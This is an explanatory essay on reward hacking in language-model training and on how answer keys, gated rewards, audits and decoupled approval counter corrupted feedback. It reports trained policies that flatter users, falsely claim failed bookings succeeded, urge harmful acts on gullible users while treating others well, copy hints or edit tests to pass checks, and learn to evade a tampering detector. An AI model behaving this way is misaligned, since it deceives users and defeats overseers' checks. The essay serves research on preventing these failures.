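# Independent outcome checks as a safeguard against a corrupted feedback channel

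## Training on a feedback signal, and what an independent check adds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by grading what it does. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already continue text and answer questions in a usable format. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this late phase, called post-training, into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify.

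A model can often influence the source of its reward. For example, a chatbot rewarded for users' thumbs-up can earn more by giving better answers or by flattering users. Flattering them is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving true quality. One safeguard is to check the result directly, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key, running the program the model wrote, or inspecting the database it was supposed to update. How much this helps depends a lot on how the check is used to calculate the reward.

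### How rewards change a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. At each training step, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A grader scores the responses. An update to the model's weights then makes high-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely, and the next step starts from the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the reasoning model R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. At this stage, the model learned only from the scores, without seeing worked solutions.

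A common recipe for turning scores into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO simply compares each response with the others in its group. The comparison yields a number called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

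A response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. Suppose four responses to the same question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the question would provide no training signal.

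If a lenient grader instead gives the same four responses 0.74, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the advantages are the same as before, +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The 0.04 difference in score now has as much effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A grader who overrates every response equally therefore does no harm, but one who slightly overrates one kind of response can steer the whole update if nothing else in the reward distinguishes the responses.

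Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is used because a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

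### Where the reward comes from

Users supply the cheapest reward signal, through their ratings or what they do next. They judge by what they can see in the conversation, so agreement, compliments and a confident tone can raise the rating of a wrong answer. Paid raters follow guidelines and have less personal stake in being agreed with or complimented. But they also approve errors they don't have time to look up, and training will then favour errors of that kind.

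Human raters are slow, so developers often use their comparisons to train a reward model, a network whose score predicts which of two responses a rater would prefer. The policy can raise this score by producing features that happened to accompany approval in the comparisons. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list length, formatting and an authoritative tone among these features. They add that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its score is least reliable. Some developers instead use a judge, a language model that grades responses, but surface features can sway it too, and it has biases from its own training. The policy can also tailor its responses to the judge, for example by assuring it that the calculation has been double-checked.

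Process rewards score each step of a response instead of its result. The policy can learn to produce steps that look rigorous, or more of whichever steps score well, without improving the result. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a process reward for video-editing agents that kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

Answer keys and tests are harder for the policy to influence. The key is fixed before training begins, and the wording of a response can't change it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such automatic checks. Its recipe replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The policy can still earn reward without solving the task. A program has to extract the final answer and decide whether it matches the key, and a poorly written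 one may accept a response that offers several answers at once. The policy can also guess the answer. In coding tasks, it can write a program that handles only the tested inputs, and an agent with write access can edit the test file.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), not to be confused with Lambert's book of the same title, notes that RLVR applies only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality.

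### Corrupted channels and independent checks

The feedback channel is the route by which a person, a simulated user or a grader model turns a response into reward. The channel is corrupted when the reward can differ from true quality in ways that the policy can bring about or exploit. The idea goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which separates the true reward from the observed one and treats corruption as a harder problem than noise. Random errors slow training but average out over many samples, whereas corruption produces an error in the same direction every time the policy repeats the behaviour that causes it. For example, if a student gives a tutor model extra marks for compliments, training teaches the model to give compliments.

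An outcome check is a test of the result itself. It is independent if the policy cannot influence its verdict and it does not share the feedback channel's errors. A check can easily meet only one of these conditions. For example, the policy may have no way to influence a second judge from the same model family, but that judge may still overrate the same long, confident answers as the judge that supplies the reward. A set of tests may share none of the channel's biases but sit in a folder the agent can overwrite.

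Everitt and colleagues observe that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the only information about a state's reward comes from that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reward. An independent check is valuable because it provides a second source of information. It may still not cover everything that matters. The answer key to an algebra exercise, for example, is about as independent as a check can be, but it can't be used to judge whether the explanation was clear.

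### One tutor, five setups

Suppose a tutor model helps a student with algebra. The student rates each reply from 0 to 1, cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and likes praise. He is happiest when the tutor calls his own mistaken solution brilliant. An answer key exists, but he has not seen it. The tutor samples four replies to one question: a plain correct reply (rated 0.4), a flattering correct reply (0.8), a plain wrong reply (0.4) and a flattering wrong reply (1.0).

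Let s be the rating, and let c be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if not. A developer can combine s and c in five ways, and the table gives the advantage each reply receives. The numbers are invented, and the weight of 2 on the rating is arbitrary.

| Setup | Reward | Right, plain | Right, flattering | Wrong, plain | Wrong, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal alone | s | −0.96 | +0.58 | −0.96 | +1.35 |
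| Check alone | c | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weighted sum | c + 2s | 0.00 | +1.23 | −1.54 | +0.31 |
| Gated reward | c × (1 + 2s) | +0.62 | +1.32 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Check used only to measure | s (c goes into a log) | −0.96 | +0.58 | −0.96 | +1.35 |

When the rating is the only reward, training most strongly reinforces replies that are both wrong and flattering. Developers train this way when they have no better signal, which is the case for most of what people want from a chatbot, but they tend to limit how much they do it. *DeepSeek-R1* used its preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because training on it for longer risked reward hacking.

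When the answer key is the only source of reward, flattery doesn't affect the advantage. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero in nearly this way, with rule-based rewards for correctness and format, and didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking. One drawback is that a bare "x = 7" earns as much reward as a patient explanation. The policy also learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

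In the table, the weighted sum of the two gives the wrong, flattering reply a positive advantage and the plain, correct one an advantage of zero. A weight below about 1.67 would fix this group, because the correct reply would then get the higher reward. A smaller weight would not help when every reply in a group is wrong, because c is then zero throughout and only the ratings separate the replies. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so a weight of 0.02 produces practically the same advantages as a weight of 2. On hard problems, then, the tutor trains on the student's liking for flattery whatever weight the developer picks. In the practitioner's account *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward rose under such a sum while its accuracy fell, and concludes that new weights only move the hack elsewhere. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for groups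 with no correct reply.

A gated reward counts the rating only if the reply passes the check. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version, for code. It adds together a reward for format, a reward for passing all the tests, and a score for the quality of the reasoning that applies only if all the tests pass. In the tutor's case, both wrong replies now get the same negative push, and a group of four wrong replies produces no update. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends making preference rewards conditional on correct execution where possible. *CONCUR* (2026) extends the design beyond code. It gates a length reward in mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing, and for writing it also gates a reward model's score.

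Verma prefers a gate that opens gradually as an answer approaches correctness, arguing that the reward then stays differentiable and that a nearly right answer should earn something. The point about differentiability is weak, since policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. The point about partial credit is better, but when Fan and colleagues tried a soft gate that scaled the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, it did worse than the hard gate.

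No gate stops the tutor from learning to flatter, either. Of the two correct replies, the flattering one still gets about twice the push, and where all four replies are correct, they again differ only in their rating. Fan and colleagues count this as a merit, because the policy can keep learning from a sound reasoning score after every response in the group passes the tests. When the rating comes from a vain student instead, the tutor keeps learning to flatter. Whether that matters depends on whether one objects to flattery from a tutor whose answers are correct.

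The remaining setup trains on the rating and uses the answer key only to record accuracy. The advantages are still computed from the rating alone, so the incentive is unchanged, but the developer can see when the rating and accuracy diverge and stop the run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar. Every 20 steps, it grades the same responses with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family, and it treats a widening gap between them as the sign of hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models for evaluation only. Neither the stronger judge nor the panel is an answer key, and *Rubric Dropout* states that its stronger judge is not ground truth. Measurement can also influence which model is kept. *Tulu 3* chose among saved versions of its model by their scores on development evaluations, which adds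 a little selection pressure to that of training.

The algebra tutor is an easy case because the key covers every question, each answer is either right or wrong, and the tutor cannot access the key. Most tasks fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The developer may be able to check only one response in ten, the agent may work on the same machine as its tests, or the key may leave out most of what users care about. When does an outcome check still remove the incentive to exploit the feedback signal under conditions like these?

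## What can be proved about corrupted rewards and audits

Theorists have studied corrupted rewards and audits with simplified learners, such as agents that move among a few states, gamblers who choose among slot machines, and models trained by idealised gradient ascent. In general, these learners can't correct a false reward just by analysing it more carefully. They need information from another source, and the results differ on how much they need and how they should use it.

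### Observed reward and true reward

Everitt and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. Their corrupt reward version adds a corruption function, which turns a state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets. It observed a high reward, but its true reward was zero because it lost every race.

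"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. If any combination of true rewards and corruptions is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a house robot might get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from its rewards that the shower is the corrupt state, because the reward for baking a cake could be just as false. Both explanations fit the data, and a robot that does well under one does badly under the other.

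Two obvious agents can still fail under milder assumptions, where at most q states are corrupt, many states have high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues construct environments of this kind in which both agents come close to the worst possible average regret. The first agent maximises the observed reward. The second treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises its best estimate of the true reward. It fails because it has no data on which states are corrupt, so it ends up favouring one value of the observed reward, and the corrupt state may be the one that shows that value.

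One remedy is to give the agent richer data. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent, which sees each state's reward only from that state, observes 0 in A and 1 in B. It can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can also observe each state's reward from the other state, and from both states it observes 0 for A and 1 for B. Any other true rewards would mean that both states are corrupt, so these must be the true ones. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state that is certainly safe, or from more than 2q states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. Occasional careful evaluations by a human can provide such data, and so can audits, which check the outcomes of only some responses or tasks.

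The proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a biased judge, because many copies of the same judge would all give the same wrong answer.

The other remedy keeps the same rewards but optimises them less hard. A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward passes a threshold, and picks one at random. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Everitt and colleagues tried this in a small gridworld where one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The quantilising agent's observed reward was about the same, but its true reward was between 0.67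 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. Randomisation works when good options outnumber corrupt ones, as they do in a grid with one corrupt tile. This may not be true of a chatbot, which may have as many ways to flatter as to answer well.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Cross-checking is harder when the agent can influence every feedback channel. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose that the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The update then changes the probability of the action the agent asked about. The supervisor scores that action's overall desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can maximise each score separately without planning ahead.

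Suppose the agent carries out an action that adds 5 to every score. The supervisor's opinion of the other action then arrives 5 points too high, whatever that action is. Tampering therefore gains no advantage over other actions, just as a uniformly generous grader leaves the advantages in GRPO unchanged. In symbols, let δ be the supervisor's true approval of the queried action k in state s, and let c be the corruption that the executed action causes. The expected update is

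E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The corruption separates out because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. Only the true approval therefore affects the expected update.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe the simulated 3D world in which the team tested this idea. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away, and measures tampering as the difference between the number written to the blocks and the number read back. In the main task, the agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a room containing an apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues report these results:

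| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from switching to approval of single actions, which removes the benefit of setting up later tampering. The supervisor was also unusually good, since it was a network trained on the true rewards.

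A policy can learn to evade a check it is trained against, as Uesato and colleagues found with the detector. It caught every episode with tampering when they tried it on an agent trained without it. The agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling works only if the corruption raises the score of every queried action equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score specifically when the agent asks about them. A chatbot's flattery is often of this kind. If one reply puts the student in a good mood and he then rates a different reply too generously, decoupling removes the incentive to cheer him up, but it doesn't help when he is rating the flattering reply itself.

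### How many verified rewards are enough

Audits avoid this problem because they reveal the true reward, but they cost money. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) studies how many audits a learner needs in a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. With honest rewards, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. An attacker who sees each choice and its reward can break this guarantee by falsifying about log T rewards. The attacker only has to pick one inferior machine and report zero whenever the gambler plays any other.

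If the gambler can verify a round's true reward, about log T verifications over T rounds are enough to restore the original guarantee, however many other rewards the attacker falsifies. No algorithm can do this if its number of verifications grows more slowly than log T. One simple method verifies every play until it has identified the best machine with high confidence, then plays that machine from then on and ignores all further rewards. A million rounds require only about twice as many verifications as a thousand. The difference between the machines' average payouts matters more, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of verifications.

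A fixed budget gives a weaker result. With K machines, B verified rewards and an attacker who can falsify every other reward, there is always some problem on which the regret is at least proportional to T√(K/B). This is compatible with the logarithmic result because there the number of verifications can rise as the machines become harder to tell apart, whereas here the budget is set before the hardest problem is chosen. To work out how many audits are enough, a developer therefore needs to know the length of training and have some idea of how much better the desired behaviour is than the alternatives.

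Training a language model only loosely resembles a bandit problem. A gambler can play the same machine thousands of times, but a policy rarely writes the same long response twice, so auditing one response helps with others only if the model generalises. The simple method also gets its guarantee by discarding the corrupted rewards, whereas developers often want to keep user ratings to catch what an outcome check misses.

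### When training increases accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a setting closer to language-model training, in which an automatic check gives a reward of 1 or 0 and sometimes passes wrong answers. They class each response as correct, an accepted error (which they call a hack) or rejected, and assume that the check never rejects a correct response. Let p be the probability that the check accepts a response, and let q be the share of accepted responses that are errors. The expected reward is p, so it doesn't depend on q. If p rises from 60% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the expected reward rises by half, but the probability of a correct response falls from 48% to 36%.

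To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. For each group of responses, they take the direction in parameter space that most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

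(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term on the left is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose that rejected answers ignore a hint in the prompt, correct answers use it sensibly, and accepted errors copy it. Learning to rely on the hint can then lead the policy to copy it instead of using it sensibly. Leakage can also be negative, which protects correctness.

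The term on the right is hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term rises with q and is never negative. The policy generates its own training data, so more accepted errors in its samples mean a stronger push towards accepted errors. This feedback loop isn't inevitable, because the directions change during training and leakage may become negative enough to stop it.

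Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with eight prompts in which leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the two terms cancelled at a starting threshold of q = 0.25. Starting from q = 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together. Starting from q = 0.3, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and from q = 0.5 it fell throughout, even though acceptance kept rising. They also kept the starting q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage at −3 the decline disappeared, and with leakage at +1 it came early. The initial rate of accepted errors alone therefore does not predict whether training will make them worse.

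### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a log of every prompt, response, reward, gradient and set of weights can't guarantee detection of wrong responses that the check accepted. Consider two training runs with the same prompts, check, starting model and random choices. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training never uses true correctness, so the two runs produce identical records. A monitor that reads only the record can't distinguish them, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however long the record is.

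Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help either. Swapping the labels, so that correct responses count as errors and errors as correct, leaves the record unchanged. Any update that makes errors rarer under the original labels makes correct responses rarer under the swapped ones. So no method based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors while preserving correct responses.

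This result applies only to monitors that know nothing about the task beyond what the check accepts. Someone who reads a program and notices that it overwrites its tests is using outside knowledge of what the task requires. Moya and colleagues recognise that such knowledge can rule out some of the possible labels. They exclude a guarantee from reward curves, gradient sizes and similar statistics when nothing links them to correctness.

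The same argument applies to regularisation, which adds a penalty to restrain the policy. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its reference, but not in which direction. If training starts at the reference with acceptance rate p₀ and penalty coefficient β, the divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β along the idealised path, so the probability of accepted errors can change by at most √((1 − p₀)/(2β)). For p₀ = 0.7 and β = 1, this limit is 0.39. With the same p₀ and β = 0.1, it exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict the change.

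Penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference can increase errors if the policy has become more accurate than the reference. Moya and colleagues show that penalties on the size of the reward gradient, or on changes in the relative probability of two accepted responses, provide no general guarantee either. These penalties may still help on particular tasks.

### Using audits to correct the update

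Audits add the missing information about correctness. Moya and colleagues propose projected audit correction, which audits some accepted responses and uses the errors it finds to estimate which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely. Moving the parameters the opposite way reduces those errors but may also reduce correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters.

The method therefore removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. To first order, the rest does not change total acceptance. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards errors, accepted errors become rarer and correct responses more common at that point in training.

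Guaranteeing this over a whole run takes stronger assumptions, including exact gradients and accurate audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce. Random audits can match full coverage on average if every accepted response has some known chance of being audited. The developer weights each discovered error by the inverse of that chance, so an error found with a 25% audit rate counts four times. At very low audit rates, the large weights make the estimate noisy, so a single update may move the policy in the wrong direction.

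The main experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on a puzzle that turns six digits into twelve according to a table of rules. The check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest contained errors, so a model could pass by copying the hint. Supervised training first taught the model a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with and without audits, and averaged the results over five runs:

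| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO with no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Unprojected correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Unprojected correction, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

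Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses, or 72 per run on average, prevented this. The projection did not matter for the final result, but it sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

Two features of the experiment probably made a small number of audits look sufficient. Nearly all the errors came from the same trick, so catching a few examples revealed most of what the correction needed to suppress. The method also rescales each correction to be at least as large as the ordinary update, so a handful of discovered errors can have as much effect as hundreds. That isn't true when a developer just adds audit results to the reward.

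### How large a share to audit

Adding audit results to the reward favors honest answers only if the average audit bonus outweighs the judge's preference for flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge gives a reward of 1.0 for a flattering wrong answer and 0.6 for an honest answer, which is right half the time. The developer audits a share f of the tasks and adds a bonus w for each audited answer that is correct. The flattering answer still receives 1.0, while the honest one receives 0.6 + 0.5fw on average. The honest answer therefore receives a higher average reward only if 0.5fw exceeds 0.4, which requires f to exceed 0.8 when w = 1 and 0.08 when w = 10.

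Now suppose the developer uses a gated reward on the audited tasks, so that the judge's score counts only if the answer is right. The flattering answer earns 1 − f on average, and the honest one earns 0.6(1 − f) + 0.3f. The honest answer therefore earns more if f exceeds about 0.57. The gate requires fewer audits than a small bonus but many more than a large one, because it can take away at most the judge's score.

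Both thresholds depend on how often honest answers are right. If they are right only one time in ten, the developer has to audit 40% of tasks when using a bonus of 10, or 87% when using a gate. Audits are least effective on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earn the bonus.

These calculations compare average rewards, but GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards, which cancels much of the benefit of a large bonus. The table covers groups with two flattering wrong answers, one honest right answer and one honest wrong answer, where the developer audits either the whole group or none of it. It gives the share of such groups the developer must audit before the average push on flattering answers becomes negative.

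| Reward on audited groups | Without division by the spread | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | 80% | 88% |
| Bonus of 10 | 8% | 65% |
| Gated reward | 57% | 63% |

Raising the bonus further barely helps, since the GRPO threshold never falls below about 63% for this group.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found a related limit in real training. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems, using a quick check that the model could exploit by supplying its own test function. The audit used the problems' real test suites and could cover about a third of the responses that passed the quick check. A pass earned a reward of 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and an accepted error caught by the audit −2.5. Despite this penalty, accepted errors still made up between 36% and 56% of responses late in training when audits were random.

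Using the same budget rule, Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passing responses first. Accepted errors fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits as the random schemes used. This happened because GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. In a group of 16, a lone passing response gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight passing responses gets 0.97. An audit therefore prevents more harm when it catches an error that few other responses in the group share.

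The size of the penalty also mattered. If every passing response in a group is an error and the audit only lowers those responses' rewards to that of an ordinary failure, all the rewards become equal and the group produces no update. This stops the reinforcement without discouraging the behaviour. The penalty of −2.5 reverses the advantages, so the update from the same group makes the error less likely.

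The thresholds in the illustration depend on the assumptions that the audit is accurate, that the policy chooses between only two kinds of answer and, most importantly, that the policy cannot tell which tasks the developer audits. If it can tell, the average across tasks no longer matters, because flattery still earns 1.0 and honesty 0.6 on each unaudited task. Training can then produce a policy that is honest on audited tasks and flatters on the rest. Choosing which tasks to audit at random prevents this only if every task is auditable. The auditable tasks are often the ones with answer keys, such as algebra exercises, which a policy can easily distinguish from requests for advice. The bonus then discourages flattery in the advice only if honesty learned on algebra carries over.

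## Training on human approval, with and without sight of the outcome

People usually rate advice before acting on it. A user who asks a chatbot whether he can skip a dose of medicine may give the reply a thumbs-up within a minute, while the consequences take weeks to appear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on such ratings or on a reward model fitted to them, can therefore reward advice that turns out badly. Two early experiments trained language models on approval alone and measured how their answers changed. A third delayed the rating until the user had seen a result. All three used small models from 2023 and 2024, and later work has supported some of the findings and undermined others.

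### Simulated users with exploitable ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Besides being cheap, such ratings appeal to developers because satisfied users are good for business. Running the experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical, so other language models played the users. The study covered four kinds of conversation:

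| Conversation | Situation | What earned a good rating | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful urge | Encouragement | To endorse drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error | Good news, or at least no mention of the error | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
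| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something risky | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each round, the policy held many conversations and a simulated user rated them. KTO then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated policy was used in the next round.

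The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and rarely gave harmful replies, except in some of the conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme during training. The trained policy encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before a food critic visited his restaurant. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of immunosuppressants wouldn't make much difference. In one booking conversation, the tool returned an error message that included a warning against giving false information, but the policy still told the user that the reservation had succeeded. The reward did not depend on whether the user had a table or the patient kept the new organ.

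### Targeting the few who can be exploited

Few people would approve of a chatbot recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Most gave sensible ratings, and a minority gave exploitable ones. The policy could see a short memory of each user's earlier conversations, which suggested whether the user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the policy learned to give them harmful replies while treating the others properly.

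One pair of test prompts differed only in this memory. Both came from a chef called Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The policy told the independent Mateo that it took courage to admit the harm his anger was doing, but it told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

Good ratings from the other 98% gave no protection, because the policy could satisfy those users and still treat the gullible ones differently. Audits have the same weakness when a policy can tell which tasks the developer audits. The cue can also be subtler than a memory. In further runs with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the policy could identify the gullible ones from arbitrary traits, small differences in the opening message, or what they wrote in their second message, though less reliably in some runs.

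Targeting also hides the damage from standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The score was 0.14 before training and 0.13 after training with 2% gullible users. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made the benchmark more misleading. When all the therapy users were gullible, it lowered the score to 0.06 but hardly reduced the harmful replies, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the data.

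### Why vetoes led to subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations. In most versions, the judge removed them from the training data, and in one they became examples of what not to do. A veto works much like a gated reward, with the judge as the gate. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version reliably eliminated it.

In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, yet the policy still learned to produce them. The judge let borderline replies through, and users preferred the more indulgent of these, so each update favoured indulgence. The policy then generalised to replies much more indulgent than the judge would have passed. By the later rounds, the judge was vetoing a large share of the policy's replies, but discarding a conversation doesn't teach the policy to avoid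 it.

The booking conversations failed for a different reason. The judge caught false claims of success, so the policy stopped making them. But the veto left the reward for hiding failures in place, and the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user was considering a pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles all weekend. After the tool failed, the policy agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. It never mentioned the error, and the judge did not flag the suggestion.

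An outcome check would have helped here only if the developer had designed it carefully. Comparing the reply with the tool's log would catch the false claim of success but not the remark about subtitles. Looking for a completed booking would catch neither, because the tool always failed and every conversation would score zero. The check would have to include tasks in which a booking was possible, so that discouraging the user would lose reward that an honest attempt could earn.

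### Do real users reward such replies?

The simulated users followed their prompts, so the experiment shows how exploitable ratings affect training, not how common those ratings are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence from real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that the user is the victim of a conspiracy or by writing every message for the user to send in a romance. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

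In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, and about one in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user. Both figures are well below 2%, the smallest share that Williams and colleagues report. A product with hundreds of millions of users would still collect a great many such conversations, and the number of examples may matter more to a policy than their share. Sharma and colleagues observed ratings without training on them, so their study supports the simulation's premise but doesn't test its result on real people.

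The step from biased ratings to changed behaviour has a clearer explanation than it did in 2024. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a policy that maximises a learned reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient λ. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the policy agrees with it before training. In the ideal solution, that probability changes by

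p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is the reward, m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over responses that agree, m₀ is the average over responses that don't, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

In an invented example, every agreeing response scores 1.0 and every other response scores 0.5. If the policy agrees 20% of the time at the start, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 raises this to 40%, and a coefficient of 0.1 raises it to 97%. If it agrees only 1% of the time at the start, the same coefficients raise this to 2.7% and 60%. A policy that almost never agrees with a false belief is fairly safe under light training but not under heavy training. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so sensible ratings on other prompts don't limit the change. This is consistent with policies learning to target gullible users, because those users'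 memories are part of the prompt.

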